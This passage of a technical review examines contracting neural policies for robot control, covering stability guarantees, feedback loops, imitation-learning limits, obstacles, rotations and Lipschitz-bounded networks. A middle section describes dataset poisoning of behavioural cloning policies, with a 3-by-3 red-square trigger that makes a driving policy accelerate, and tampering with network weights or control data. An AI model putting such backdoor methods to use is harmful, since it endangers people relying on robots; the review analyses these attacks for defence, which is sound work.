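| Policy | Robot | Task | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCDS | Simulated Franka arm | Lift, from 50 unfamiliar starts | Average soft-DTW error of 3.68 |
| SCDS | Simulated wheeled robot | Sine-shaped path, from 50 unfamiliar starts | Average soft-DTW error of 1.94 |
| NCDS | Real Franka arm | Sine and V-shaped paths, pushes, one obstacle | Images and video |
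| Extended NCDS | Real Franka arm | Grasping and dropping a soft object, one obstacle | Images and video |
| ELCD | None | – | – |

Abyaneh and colleagues do not report how often the simulated arm lifted the cube. The policy's state includes neither the cube's position nor the gripper's opening, so SCDS alone could not determine where or when to grasp.

Distance from the demonstrations is a poor substitute for a success rate. Suppose one gripper stays 1 cm to the side of the demonstrated path throughout and misses a small object. Its mean squared error is 1 cm². Another gripper is 10 cm off the path for a twentieth of the motion, follows it exactly the rest of the time, and picks the object up. Its error is higher, at 5 cm², even though it completed the task.

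The test on the real arm comes closest to the situation that motivates contraction, in which something disturbs a robot during a motion. An operator first guided the arm by hand through seven sine-shaped motions. During the test, someone pushed the gripper off its path, and the arm adapted and finished the motion. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues give no sizes for the pushes, no recovery times and no results for a stable policy under the same pushes. The test therefore shows that an NCDS policy can recover on real hardware, but not that it recovers better than the alternatives.

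The extended version also used a camera. The object lay in one of three places on a table, and an image network supplied its location to the policy. The operator gave seven demonstrations of grasping and seven of dropping, and the published images show the arm doing both at all three places. The paper doesn't report a success rate or a test with the object in a new place.

Speed may limit NCDS on more complicated robots. With its latent space, one velocity calculation took 10.6 milliseconds (about 94 updates per second) for a motion in three dimensions and 121 milliseconds (about 8 per second) for the 44 joint angles of the tennis player. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the system may not run in real time, although it was fast enough to control the Franka arm in their tests.

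## Does the robot itself converge when its policy contracts?

The robot sometimes converges when its policy contracts. The contraction guarantee covers the states that the policy computes, but the plant (the robot and what it touches) has its own dynamics. Whether the closed loop converges depends largely on how measurements reach the policy.

The simplest arrangement is an uninterrupted plan. The policy receives the robot's state once, at the start, and computes the whole rollout, which a low-level controller then makes the robot follow. With a restarted plan, the policy restarts from the latest measurement to compute each planned state. A feedback policy receives measurements throughout the task, keeps a latent state between them and sends commands straight to the motors, without a separate planner.

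SCDS is a planner, so its contraction theorem covers only the plan. Abyaneh and colleagues don't make clear when the policy restarts. Their equations use the robot's state only at the start, but an appendix describes the policy as if it restarted at every step.

### A push moves the robot, not the plan

If the plan runs uninterrupted and someone pushes the arm, the plan doesn't change. Its contraction rate $\gamma$ therefore doesn't affect the recovery, and the low-level controller alone pulls the arm back. If the person holds the arm for two seconds, the plan keeps advancing. On release, the arm cuts across to the plan's current position and skips part of the path, which is the kind of shortcut that contraction was supposed to prevent.

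The plan's contraction does help when two robots start from different states. Let $\hat{y}$ be the planned position and let the controller move the robot at velocity

$$\dot{x} = -c\,(x - \hat{y}).$$

The plan affects the robot without being affected by it, so the two form a cascade. A cascade of contracting parts converges as long as the first part's effect on the second is bounded. If the plan contracts at $\gamma = 2$ per second and the controller at $c = 10$ per second, two plans that start 10 cm apart, each with a robot starting on it, are 1.35 cm apart after one second, and the robots are 1.69 cm apart. The slower part limits how fast the robots converge, so with a sluggish controller, $c = 1$, they are still 6 cm apart after one second.

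The robot also lags behind a moving plan unless the controller uses the planned velocity too. When the plan moves at 20 cm per second and $c = 10$, the lag is 2 cm.

Restarting the plan lets the policy respond to a push, but it closes a loop between the policy and the robot. The latent state causes one problem, described earlier, in which repeated restarts drive even a perfectly obedient robot away from the goal. A second problem appears without any latent state. Let the policy be $\dot{y} = -2y$, and let the controller hold each planned position as its target until the next restart, $T$ seconds later. With $c = 10$, each interval multiplies the robot's distance from the goal by

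$$1 - \left(1 - e^{-2T}\right)\left(1 - e^{-10T}\right).$$

| Restart interval | Robot's actual rate (per second) | Recovery from 10 cm to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.22 | 1.9 s |
| 10 ms | 0.19 | 12 s |
| 1 ms | 0.02 | 116 s |

The policy alone would need 1.15 seconds. Measuring more often slows the robot, because each new target lies barely ahead of it and the robot covers only a fraction of that distance before the next restart. Commanding a velocity equal to the planned step divided by $T$ avoids the slowdown.

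A high rate can also destabilise this loop. If measurements arrive $\tau$ seconds late, the robot follows $\dot{x}(t) = -\gamma\,x(t - \tau)$, which converges only when $\gamma\tau$ is below $\pi/2$. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, any rate above 15.7 per second produces growing oscillations.

### When contracting parts form a loop

Take a policy with latent state $z$ and a robot with state $x$, where each feeds the other:

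$$\dot{x} = -x + kz, \qquad \dot{z} = -z + kx.$$

Each part contracts at rate 1 when the other's signal is a fixed input. The coupled system has eigenvalues $-1 + k$ and $-1 - k$, so it diverges whenever $k$ exceeds 1. At $k = 1.5$, the sum $x + z$ doubles about every 1.4 seconds.

Contraction cannot rule this out because it compares trajectories under the same input, whereas two robots in different states send the policy different measurements. The Lipschitz bound then matters, and contraction alone does not limit it. For example, the system $\dot{x} = -x + bu$ contracts at rate 1 for every $b$, but its Lipschitz bound is $|b|$.

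The small-gain condition combines the two bounds. Measure the size of a signal by the square root of its summed squares over time, and write $\Delta y$ and $\Delta u$ for the differences between two trajectories in the measurements and the commands. If the robot has Lipschitz bound $L_r$ and the policy has $L_p$, then

$$\|\Delta y\| \le L_r\|\Delta u\| + c_r, \qquad \|\Delta u\| \le L_p\|\Delta y\| + c_p,$$

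where $c_r$ and $c_p$ come from the different starting states. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\|\Delta y\| \le \frac{L_r c_p + c_r}{1 - L_r L_p}$$

provided that $L_r L_p < 1$. A difference whose total size over all time is finite must die out. In the example both bounds are $k$, so the condition is $k^2 < 1$, which is exact here.

The small-gain condition is generally stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for signs and timing, which useful feedback depends on. If the robot responds to $-kz$ instead of $kz$, for example, the eigenvalues become $-1 \pm ik$ and the loop converges for every $k$, though the condition holds only for $k < 1$.

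Barbara and colleagues use the same condition inside the R2DN, between its linear part and its deep network. They argue that this sacrifices little flexibility, since training can rescale both halves of the loop to satisfy the condition. When one half is a robot, training can rescale only the policy. If the robot is unstable on its own, like a drone or a balancing machine, it generally has no finite Lipschitz bound, and another controller has to stabilise it first.

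### Feeding the network prediction errors

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps training unconstrained by changing the network's input. A base controller, designed beforehand, already stabilises the plant. An observer runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and predicts each measurement. The network receives only the prediction error (the measurement minus the prediction) and adds a correction to the base controller's command. When the network is a REN, the method is called the Youla-REN, after the Youla parameterisation, a 1970s result that expresses every stabilising linear controller in terms of one freely chosen stable system.

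Why is a prediction error safer than a measurement? Suppose the plant is

$$x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t,$$

where $u$ is the command, $w$ is an unknown disturbance and the sensors measure $x$ exactly. The observer knows the command, so it predicts $ax_t + u_t$. The prediction error is then $w_t$, whatever the network did. The network cannot influence its own input, so the loop has become a cascade from the disturbance through the network to the plant. Any contracting network with a finite Lipschitz bound leaves the whole system contracting. A REN is such a network for every parameter setting, so training needs no stability constraint.

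The command also cancels when the plant is linear and the sensors measure only part of the state, because the plant and the observer respond to it identically. Barbara and colleagues prove how far this cancellation extends.

| Plant | Measurements | Closed loop for every contracting, Lipschitz network | Does the design cover every contracting, Lipschitz closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial and noisy | Contracting and Lipschitz | Yes |
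| Nonlinear | Exact, full state | Contracting and Lipschitz | Yes |
| Nonlinear | Partial and noisy | Gaps shrink to a size set by the disturbance | Yes, for certain base controllers and observers |

The answers in the last column mean that this structure does not, in principle, rule out better controllers of that kind, because some setting of a flexible enough network reproduces or closely approximates any that exist.

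The theorems require strong assumptions. In the partially observed case, the plant under its base controller must already contract and have a finite Lipschitz bound. The observer must also contract, and once its estimate is correct, it must match the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. The theorems only preserve contraction that a designer has already achieved by other means, and for a robot arm, designing the base controller may be the harder part of the job.

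### Losing contraction to a disturbance

The third row of the table is weaker because a nonlinear plant lets the command back into the prediction error. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which the plant and its observer are

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5|x_t| + u_t + w_t, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = 0.5|\hat{x}_t| + u_t.$$

The plant already halves the distance between any two trajectories at each step, so the base controller does nothing. The network is the function $u = \min(2.5 - 5e,\ 0)$ of the prediction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It has no memory, so it contracts trivially, and its Lipschitz bound is 5.

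Under the same constant disturbance of 2, two trajectories that start differently can stay apart forever. If the plant starts at 0 and its observer at $-1$, the plant settles at about $-1.4$. If the plant starts at $-1$ and its observer at 0, the plant ends up cycling through about 6.3, $-0.9$ and $-9.3$. This happens because the prediction error depends on $|x| - |\hat{x}|$, which depends on where earlier commands have put the plant and the observer. The effect of those commands would cancel without the absolute values.

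A property that Barbara and colleagues call d-tube contraction still holds. The gap between two trajectories is at most an exponentially decaying term plus a constant times the largest disturbance. This is possible because the observer's contraction limits the prediction error no matter what the network does. In the example, the limit approaches $2/(1 - 0.5) = 4$. But the constant that multiplies the disturbance also depends on the network, so training can widen the tube.

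If there is no disturbance and the observer's initial estimate is correct, the system contracts fully. If only the initial estimate is wrong, gaps between trajectories still vanish exponentially, but a tiny gap may first grow to a size set by the estimation error. A real arm is nonlinear, has noisy sensors and is always subject to disturbances, so only the tube guarantee applies unless the designer also limits the network's Lipschitz bound.

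### When the model is wrong

An error in the model closes the loop again, even for a linear plant with perfect sensors. Suppose the observer's model halves the state at each step under the base controller, but the real plant multiplies it by 0.6:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + \tilde{u}_t, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + \tilde{u}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{u}$ is the network's correction. The prediction error is now $0.1$ times the previous state, which the network's earlier corrections influenced. If the network multiplies the prediction error by a positive $q$, the closed loop is stable only when $q$ is below 4. With a perfect model, it would be stable for every $q$.

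The small-gain condition gives the same limit. The plant's map from the correction to the prediction error has a Lipschitz bound of $0.1/(1 - 0.6) = 0.25$, so the network's bound must stay below 4. A REN with a prescribed Lipschitz bound can meet such a limit without constraining training, but setting the limit requires estimating a bound on how wrong the model can be. Barbara and colleagues say that tight estimates of this bound are critically needed for complex systems such as robots.

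They also make the limit less restrictive by placing a fixed linear filter in front of the network. The filter allows more gain at frequencies where the model error has little effect and less gain where the effect is larger, so the worst frequency's limit doesn't have to apply everywhere.

### What the experiments tested

All three Youla-REN experiments are simulations. The first uses a nonlinear system with three states, two of which the sensors measure, and a cost that penalises only control effort. Applying no control would minimise this cost but leave the system unstable. The Youla-REN kept the system stable at a substantially lower cost than the base controller.

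The second is a two-state linear system whose best controller is very close to unstable. Barbara and colleagues compared the Youla-REN with a REN that received the measurements directly and added its output to the same base controller. This alternative, called residual learning, often produced unstable controllers during training. Two of its saved controllers performed well over the 100-second training horizon but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN came close to the best possible cost and stayed stable throughout.

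The third test is a cart balancing a 10-metre pole. The pole's mass ranges from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, but the model was built for 0.2 kg. An LSTM (a standard recurrent network) trained by residual learning did well over most of this range but became unstable with light poles. The Youla-REN with a limited Lipschitz bound was stable across the range and performed nearly as well as an optimal controller with fixed gains that was given the true mass.

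This experiment also shows how much the choice of input matters. When Barbara and colleagues gave the residual design the same kind of guarantee, its performance dropped sharply. The command affects the full measurement much more than it affects the prediction error, so the small-gain condition allows the residual policy less gain. Both designs used a filter of the same shape, and their published settings allowed the Youla-REN about 230 times as much gain.

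The results are good evidence that a stability guarantee helps training as well as deployment. They are weaker evidence about robots, because the cart-and-pole test uses a linear approximation and the only nonlinear test is an academic example.

### Related controllers

Several groups use the same idea with different assumptions. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) starts from a plant that is already stable, with its full state measured, and describes every controller that keeps it stable. Stability here means finite gain, which limits the size of the output relative to the input. This is weaker than a Lipschitz bound. The function $u \sin u$ never exceeds its input in size, but its slope grows without limit, so two nearly equal inputs can give very different outputs. A finite-gain guarantee limits a robot's response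 relative to the size of the disturbance, but it doesn't guarantee that two disturbed robots converge.

Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) also use finite gain, but with a faster network, in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*. Their controller stacks linear dynamical systems with static nonlinear layers between them. Unlike a REN, this stack can process a long sequence in parallel on a GPU. Every parameter setting keeps the controller's gain below a limit, which the designer sets just under the inverse of the plant's gain. The loop is then stable during and after training, by the small-gain theorem. They demonstrate this on a team of wheeled robots that hold a formation and avoid collisions.

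For these layers, using the weaker notion may lose little. A stable linear system's gain is also its Lipschitz bound, and the static layers have Lipschitz bounds by design, so the product of the layers' bounds also limits how much the output changes when the input changes. Such a controller could probably support a convergence guarantee if the plant had a Lipschitz bound instead of a gain. Zakwan and colleagues also warn that discretizing a continuous-time controller generally does not preserve its gain. Their controller avoids this problem because it is discrete from the start.

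Pries and Ryll (2025) come closest to testing the Youla idea in flight, in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*. They added a REN to a conventional quadrotor controller. The REN receives the difference between the measured state and a one-step prediction, along with upcoming points on the reference path, and outputs a correction to the commanded acceleration. They trained it entirely in simulation and flew it on a real quadrotor without further tuning.

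The proof is too limited to support the "universal stability guarantees" claimed in the abstract. It assumes that the base controller makes the closed loop contract, that the model is exact and that disturbances do not depend on the state. Air drag depends on velocity, so it violates the last assumption unless the model includes it. Pries and Ryll acknowledge that a model error creates a feedback loop through the REN and that stability then requires a Lipschitz bound. The assumption about the base controller is also doubtful. The geometric controllers it is based on are stable from almost every orientation, but a system cannot contract everywhere if even a few starting states never reach the target.

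### Certifying the robot and the policy together

The other approach is to learn a feedback policy for a modelled robot and check the contraction condition on the closed loop itself. This needs no base controller, but the guarantee no longer holds for every parameter setting.

*ContractionPPO* trains a four-legged robot to do a handstand on a moving platform. It adds a penalty to the loss for states where the distance between the robot and its target trajectory, weighted by a learned metric, doesn't shrink fast enough. The metric network takes the body's position and velocity as inputs, which are available only in simulation, but the policy takes joint angles, so it can run on the real robot.

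The robot trained with *ContractionPPO* stayed within a circle of radius 0.8 metres, even in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second that it had not encountered in training, while robots trained by three other methods left the circle. The paper's text gives average failure rates of 10% for *ContractionPPO* and 89% for the same learning algorithm without the metric, but its table lists 0% and 99%.

The penalty covers only sampled states, and at each one only the direction from the robot to its target. To certify contraction more broadly, the paper offers a theorem that bounds the contraction condition using Lipschitz limits on the networks, and its proof has a sign error. The condition for a requested rate $\alpha$ contains $+\alpha$, because a faster rate is harder to achieve, but the printed bound contains $-\alpha$, so requesting a faster rate makes the test easier to pass. For the unstable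 system $\dot{x} = x$ with a constant metric, the theorem's conditions hold for any $\alpha$ above 2, even though the gaps between trajectories grow.

Correcting the sign does not fix the theorem. The test requires the sum to be negative, but every other term in the bound is a norm or a product of norms, so the corrected sum can never fall below zero. Norms cannot distinguish a force that pulls trajectories together from one that pushes them apart. The handstand experiments are evidence that the policy is robust, but the paper does not prove that the closed loop contracts.

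Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, do obtain a certificate, for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They also train a policy and a metric together, but they check whole regions instead of samples. Interval analysis takes a range for each state variable and computes bounds on each entry of the contraction matrix. If the contraction condition holds for every matrix within those bounds, it holds at every state in the region.

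Interval analysis treats repeated appearances of a variable as independent, so equivalent formulas can give different results. Contraction requires a value of zero or less. In the paper's one-variable example, the usual form of the condition gives a range from $-5.75$ to $1.5$, which is inconclusive, but an equivalent form gives $-5$ to $0$ and passes. The number of matrices is also a problem, because a 10 by 10 matrix with a range for each entry has $2^{100}$ extreme cases. A known theorem about such matrices reduces the check to $2^{10} = 1024$.

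Training took under 11 minutes on a desktop computer. The certified region is 20 metres wide in each direction and includes speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. The closed loop is certified to contract at a rate of 0.1 per second throughout this region. The metric's limits are 1 and 50, so $K$ is at most $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. For trajectories that stay suitably inside the region, an initial error of 10 cm is therefore certain to fall to 1 cm within 43 seconds, a long time for a drone.

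The certificate also doesn't prevent a drone from leaving the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues provide a simple sufficient condition: a drone stays inside if it starts within r/7.1 of the reference trajectory, where r is the radius of a ball around the trajectory that fits inside the region. For a drone that hovers level at the centre, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians is the tightest, so the condition covers starts at most 5.6 cm from the hover point, provided that the rest of the initial state matches the reference exactly. A more careful calculation with the learned metric could cover more. In the simulations, the drones started all over the region, and some left it before they returned and converged. The certificate doesn't guarantee results this good, and it doesn't account for the motors' limits either.

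### Why imitation errors can grow in a loop

All of these guarantees rely on a model of the robot, or at least a bound on its response. An imitation policy that learns only from recorded states and commands has neither. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such a policy can make very large errors, even when the effects of disturbances die out exponentially fast both in the robot on its own and under the expert's control.

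Their theorem covers smooth policies that choose a command from the current state, either deterministically or with noise that doesn't depend on the state. For some families of stable robots and smooth experts, any such policy trained by imitation makes errors in operation that exceed the achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with task length, whichever algorithm trained it.

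The proof uses two possible robots, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. For instance, the command $u = -x$ turns $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$ into $x_{t+1} = -0.5x_t$, which is stable. The same command turns a robot with the opposite response, $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - u_t$, into $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t$, which is unstable. Doing nothing would be safe for both robots. In this example, the recorded motion would show which robot produced it. The paper's construction hides the difference, so a learner that imitates the demonstrations well has to risk destabilising one of the robots.

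In the accompanying simulation, plain behavioural cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy had smaller errors, especially when it executed four or eight commands at a time without observing the state in between. Sending no commands gave larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own.

A restarted plan is a smooth function from the current state to the next target, so this theorem covers it if we count the planned state as the command and treat the low-level controller as part of an unknown robot. Making the plan contract doesn't exclude the bad cases, because the theorem applies to every smooth policy of this kind, however it was trained.

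The theorem does not apply to a plan executed without interruption, because such a plan never reacts to the robot's drift. Committing to several commands at a time helps for the same reason. The plan leaves the drift to a low-level controller, which an engineer has usually designed with knowledge of the robot that the theorem's learner lacks. The theorem also does not apply to a feedback policy with a latent state, because the policy's commands depend on more than the current state, but that alone does not make its loop stable.

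Simchowitz and colleagues also show that even plain cloning can avoid the exponential growth if the demonstrations are varied enough and the expert is smooth and stabilises the robot. If the robot is unstable without control, no method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations can avoid this growth in every case. The designer then needs a model, further interaction or demonstrations that include recoveries, even if the policy contracts.

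## Which robot failures can a contracting policy still produce?

Even if a plan contracts and the robot follows it perfectly, the robot can end up in the wrong place. The policy $\dot{x} = -2(x - x^*)$ contracts at rate 2 with $K = 1$ for every $x^*$, whether $x^*$ is on a shelf or at a person's hand. A directly parameterised network contracts however badly training goes. If someone pushes the arm off a dangerous path, it will return to that path as reliably as it would to a safe one.

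Convergence tests cannot detect a misplaced goal, because adding a constant to the output of SCDS moves its goal without changing the distances between rollouts. Finding the error requires comparing the rollouts with the intended task.

An attacker who changes the free numbers of a REN can make it perform a different task but cannot make it diverge. Changing the weights computed from those numbers, however, can make it diverge. In the one-neuron network from earlier, $\dot{x} = -x - \sigma(-0.4x)$, changing $A$ from $-1$ to $1$ makes every nonzero state diverge from the origin. A robot could recheck the matrix inequality whenever it loads the weights, using stored copies of $P$ and $\Lambda$. A digital signature on the file would also catch changes that keep the network contracting.

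### Poisoned demonstrations

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained policies to drive a simulated racing car from images. They added a red square of 3 by 3 pixels to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, about 2.3% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The poisoned policies accelerated in 96% of frames that contained the square, compared with 31% without poisoning. Their average reward in normal driving was 839, compared with 841 without poisoning, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack. Showing the square at up to 100 moments when the policy was confident about a different action cut the average reward from 833 to $-4732$, while showing it at random moments cut the reward only to 795.

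These policies were not contractive, so the following claims about contractive policies are inferred, not measured. An unforced contracting policy has one equilibrium, so an attacker cannot hide a second destination in a part of the state space that tests rarely visit. With $K = 1$, a hidden detour is also impossible, because rollouts that start 1 cm apart stay within 1 cm of each other, but a large $K$ allows detours.

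However, the attacker can change where the arm ends up from every starting position. Abyaneh and colleagues assume that all demonstrations end at the same target. If the attacker moves the end of one of seven demonstrations by 35 cm, the single end point with the lowest mean squared error moves by 5 cm. An ordinary test could reveal this shift if someone measures where the arm stops.

A camera gives the attacker more options. In the policy $\dot{x} = -2(x - q)$, a network computes the target $q$ from an image. This policy contracts under any shared sequence of images, whatever the network computes. If poisoning trains the network to output a different target when the image contains a red square, every robot whose camera captures the square converges towards that target. A Lipschitz bound on the network would limit how far the square can move the target. With colour values between 0 and 1,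 a 3 by 3 pixel square changes an image by at most $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$ in Euclidean norm, so a bound of 1 cm per unit keeps the target within 5.2 cm of where it would be without the square. But a bound that tight may make the network worse at locating real objects.

Poisoned data can also undermine the controller beneath the policy. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers a linear plant whose controller an engineer computes from recorded data. Without knowing the plant's dynamics, an attacker can alter the recorded states so that each closed-loop eigenvalue $\lambda$ appears to be $\lambda + \delta$. The design ensures $|\lambda + \delta| < 1$, so the loop looks stable. If $|\delta| \ge 2$, however, every true eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, and the real loop is unstable. Adding a contracting network to such a controller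 would not fix the instability, although a comparison with fresh measurements would probably reveal a distortion this large.

### Several goals and repeating motions

An unforced contracting policy has only one equilibrium, so it cannot send a robot to one of two bins depending on where the robot starts. A policy that isn't contracting can have two stable goals, but *Avoidance of Concave Obstacles through Rotation of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2023) notes that a continuous system with several attractors must have a boundary between the regions that lead to each one. Two robots that start on opposite sides of that boundary end up at different goals, however close together they start.

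A contracting policy can receive the choice as an input instead. In their extended paper, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues make the policy depend on a task variable such as the target state. The policy then has one equilibrium for each value of the variable, and another component has to choose that value reliably. Suppose the bins are 60 cm apart, $\gamma = 2$ per second, and an uncertain image network switches between them every half second. The arm ends up swinging about 14 cm to either side of the midpoint and never reaches either bin, even though the policy contracts throughout.

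An unforced contracting policy cannot sustain a walking gait either, but it can with a clock signal as input. If the input repeats every $T$ seconds, a rollout and a copy of it shifted by $T$ seconds obey the same equation with the same input. Contraction shrinks the gap between them to zero, so the motion settles into a cycle of period $T$.

The drawback is that the clock fixes the timing. If a robot stumbles, the clock keeps running, and the policy pulls the leg towards the position scheduled for that moment. Transverse contraction avoids this because it requires trajectories to converge to the same closed path but lets their timing differ. The Lurie networks described earlier use a weaker form of contraction that also permits cycles.

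### Getting around obstacles

Contraction can be used to check whether a push could cause a collision. After a push of size $d$, a correctly restarted plan stays within $Kd$ of the undisturbed one at every moment. If the undisturbed plan passes 5 cm from a post and $K = 1$, a 4 cm push cannot make the new plan hit it. If $K = 2$, the bound allows a deviation of 8 cm, which does not rule out a collision.

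An obstacle in the middle of the workspace causes a more basic problem. Suppose a gripper moves in a plane around a post, and consider a loop of starting states that surrounds the post. If every start converges to the same stable goal under a continuous velocity field, the loop eventually shrinks to a small curve near the goal that no longer surrounds the post. A moving loop can only get free of the post by passing through it, so from at least one start, the gripper hits the post or fails to reach the goal. The same argument works in three dimensions for an obstacle with free space all around it, using a sphere of starts instead of a loop.

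Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues claim that NCDS can avoid obstacles and still contract, citing an earlier paper for the proof. They multiply the policy's velocity by a matrix from *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (Huber, Slotine and Billard, 2021). The matrix scales the part of the velocity that points towards or away from a reference point inside the obstacle by $1 - 1/\Gamma$, and the part along the surface by $1 + 1/\Gamma$. Here $\Gamma$ equals 1 on the surface and grows with distance, so the first factor is zero on the surface and the robot cannot enter the obstacle.

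A small example disproves the claim. Put a round post of radius 1 at the origin and the goal at $x^* = (-3, 0)$, and let the original policy be $\dot{x} = -(x - x^*)$, which contracts at rate 1 with $K = 1$. With $\Gamma = r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the post's centre, a robot directly behind the post moves along the line to the goal according to

$$\dot{r} = -\left(1 - \frac{1}{r^2}\right)(r + 3).$$

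The speed falls to zero at $r = 1$, so the robot stops against the post at a second equilibrium, which a contracting system cannot have. At the surface, the angle $\theta$ from this line obeys $\dot{\theta} = 6\sin\theta$, so a small sideways gap grows at a rate of 6. Two robots that start on either side of the line pass the post on opposite sides, however close together they start, so no finite $K$ bounds the ratio of their later gap to their initial one.

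Every robot off this line still gets around the post and reaches the goal, so the matrix is useful even though it destroys contraction. Huber and colleagues proved that robots inside a suitably shaped wall avoid the wall and converge to the goal. Their theorem doesn't guarantee contraction, and the space it covers has no post to go around.

The method also requires the obstacle's position and shape, and in NCDS it protects only the end of the arm, so the elbow can still hit something. If an object covers the goal, no policy can reach the goal and avoid the object, so a separate safety system has to stop the robot or choose another goal.

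### Large rotations

Orientation creates a similar problem without any obstacle. Suppose a wrist turns freely about one axis and has a stable goal angle. The wrist must turn backwards when it is just past the goal and forwards when it is just short of it. If the velocity is continuous, it must also be zero somewhere on the rest of the circle, which is a second equilibrium. Topology also rules out a single goal that attracts every orientation in three dimensions.

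NCDS represents an orientation as a vector along the rotation axis, with length equal to the rotation angle. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues limit their guarantee to angles below 180°, so it doesn't contradict the topological result. But physical orientations can still move apart while their coordinates converge. For example, rotations of 179° and $-179°$ about the same axis are 2° apart physically but 358° apart in the coordinates. With $\dot{r} = -2r$, two wrists that start at these orientations rotate in opposite directions and are physically 179° apart after 0.35 seconds.

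This can matter in practice because the published control loop converts the measured orientation to a vector at every step. Suppose the goal is at 170° and someone pushes the wrist 15° past it. The conversion turns the new angle, 185°, into $-175°$, so the wrist may rotate 345° the other way instead of 15° back. The conversion also amplifies measurement errors near 180°, because it multiplies a difference between matrix entries by $\zeta/(2\sin\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the rotation angle. That factor is 0.5 for small angles and about 90 at 179°. Measuring angles from an orientation in the middle of the demonstrations keeps most tasks away from 180°.

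### Solver steps, limits and contact

A policy that contracts on paper can diverge on a computer. As shown earlier, Euler steps of 0.05 seconds multiply the state of $\dot{x} = -50x$ by $-1.5$. For a policy that contracts at rate $\gamma$ in a constant metric, let $\ell$ be the Lipschitz bound of its velocity in the same metric. One Euler step then multiplies the squared gap between two trajectories by at most

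$$1 - 2\gamma\,\Delta t + \ell^2\,\Delta t^2,$$

which is below 1 when $\Delta t < 2\gamma/\ell^2$. For $\dot{x} = -50x$, the limit is 0.04 seconds. If $\gamma$ is only 0.5 and $\ell$ is 50, steps below 0.4 milliseconds are certain to be safe, although longer ones may also work.

Martinelli and colleagues warn that a discretised model may lose its contraction, and they point to solvers that preserve it. One is implicit Euler, which evaluates the velocity at the end of the step: $x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_{t+1})\,\Delta t$. In a constant metric, each step multiplies the gap between two trajectories by at most $1/(1 + \gamma\,\Delta t)$ for any step size, but the computer has to solve an equation at every step.

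Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues found that NCDS needs an adaptive solver to be reliable, but the computing time then varies. This may delay commands, and delays can destabilise a policy that restarts from measurements, as shown earlier.

Motor limits also break the guarantee. Suppose a robot is 30 cm from its goal and its policy contracts at $\gamma = 2$ per second. It should come within 1 cm in 1.7 seconds, but with a speed limit of 10 cm per second it takes 3.3 seconds. The gap between two such robots doesn't shrink while both move towards the goal from the same side at top speed.

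If the robot is unstable without control, a motor limit can make recovery impossible. Take $\dot{x} = x + u$ with the command $u = -3x$. Without a limit on $u$, the closed loop contracts at rate 2. If the motor limits $u$ to between $-1$ and 1, a robot pushed beyond $x = 1$ moves away from the goal and cannot return.

Contact with objects abruptly changes the robot's dynamics. If a height estimate from a camera puts a table's surface 1 cm too low, a contracting plan may end 1 cm inside the real table. A controller that acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2000 newtons per metre then presses down with 20 newtons. Contact can also separate robots that start in almost the same position. If two pegs come down on either side of a hole's edge under identical commands, one drops in and the other stays on the surface.

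Revay and colleagues note that many robotics methods use passivity, the limit on released energy described earlier, to keep contact stable. Connecting two passive systems gives another passive system. They provide a direct parameterisation that makes a REN passive for every parameter setting. Passivity could help a feedback policy that turns measured velocity into force, but it doesn't correct a plan that ends inside the table.

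### Noise and adversarial inputs

Measurement noise and adversarial attacks change the policy's input, so limiting their effect requires a Lipschitz bound as well as contraction. If a camera's estimate of a target's position is off by a constant 5 cm, a policy that steers the robot towards that estimate will leave it 5 cm from the target, whatever the contraction rate.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) measured how much Lipschitz bounds help policies trained by reinforcement learning to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. An ordinary network failed when its measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late or when an attacker altered them by at most 0.11. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 kept the pendulum up in both cases, and without disturbances it did almost as well as the ordinary network. A bound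 of 3 made performance worse, probably because swinging a pendulum up requires sharp changes in torque.

They also tested policies that play the video game Pong from images. The attacker altered each image to change the network's output as much as possible. The last two columns show how large the noise or attack had to be, on average, before the policy lost.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Score without attack (maximum 21) | Random noise | Attack |
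|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 |

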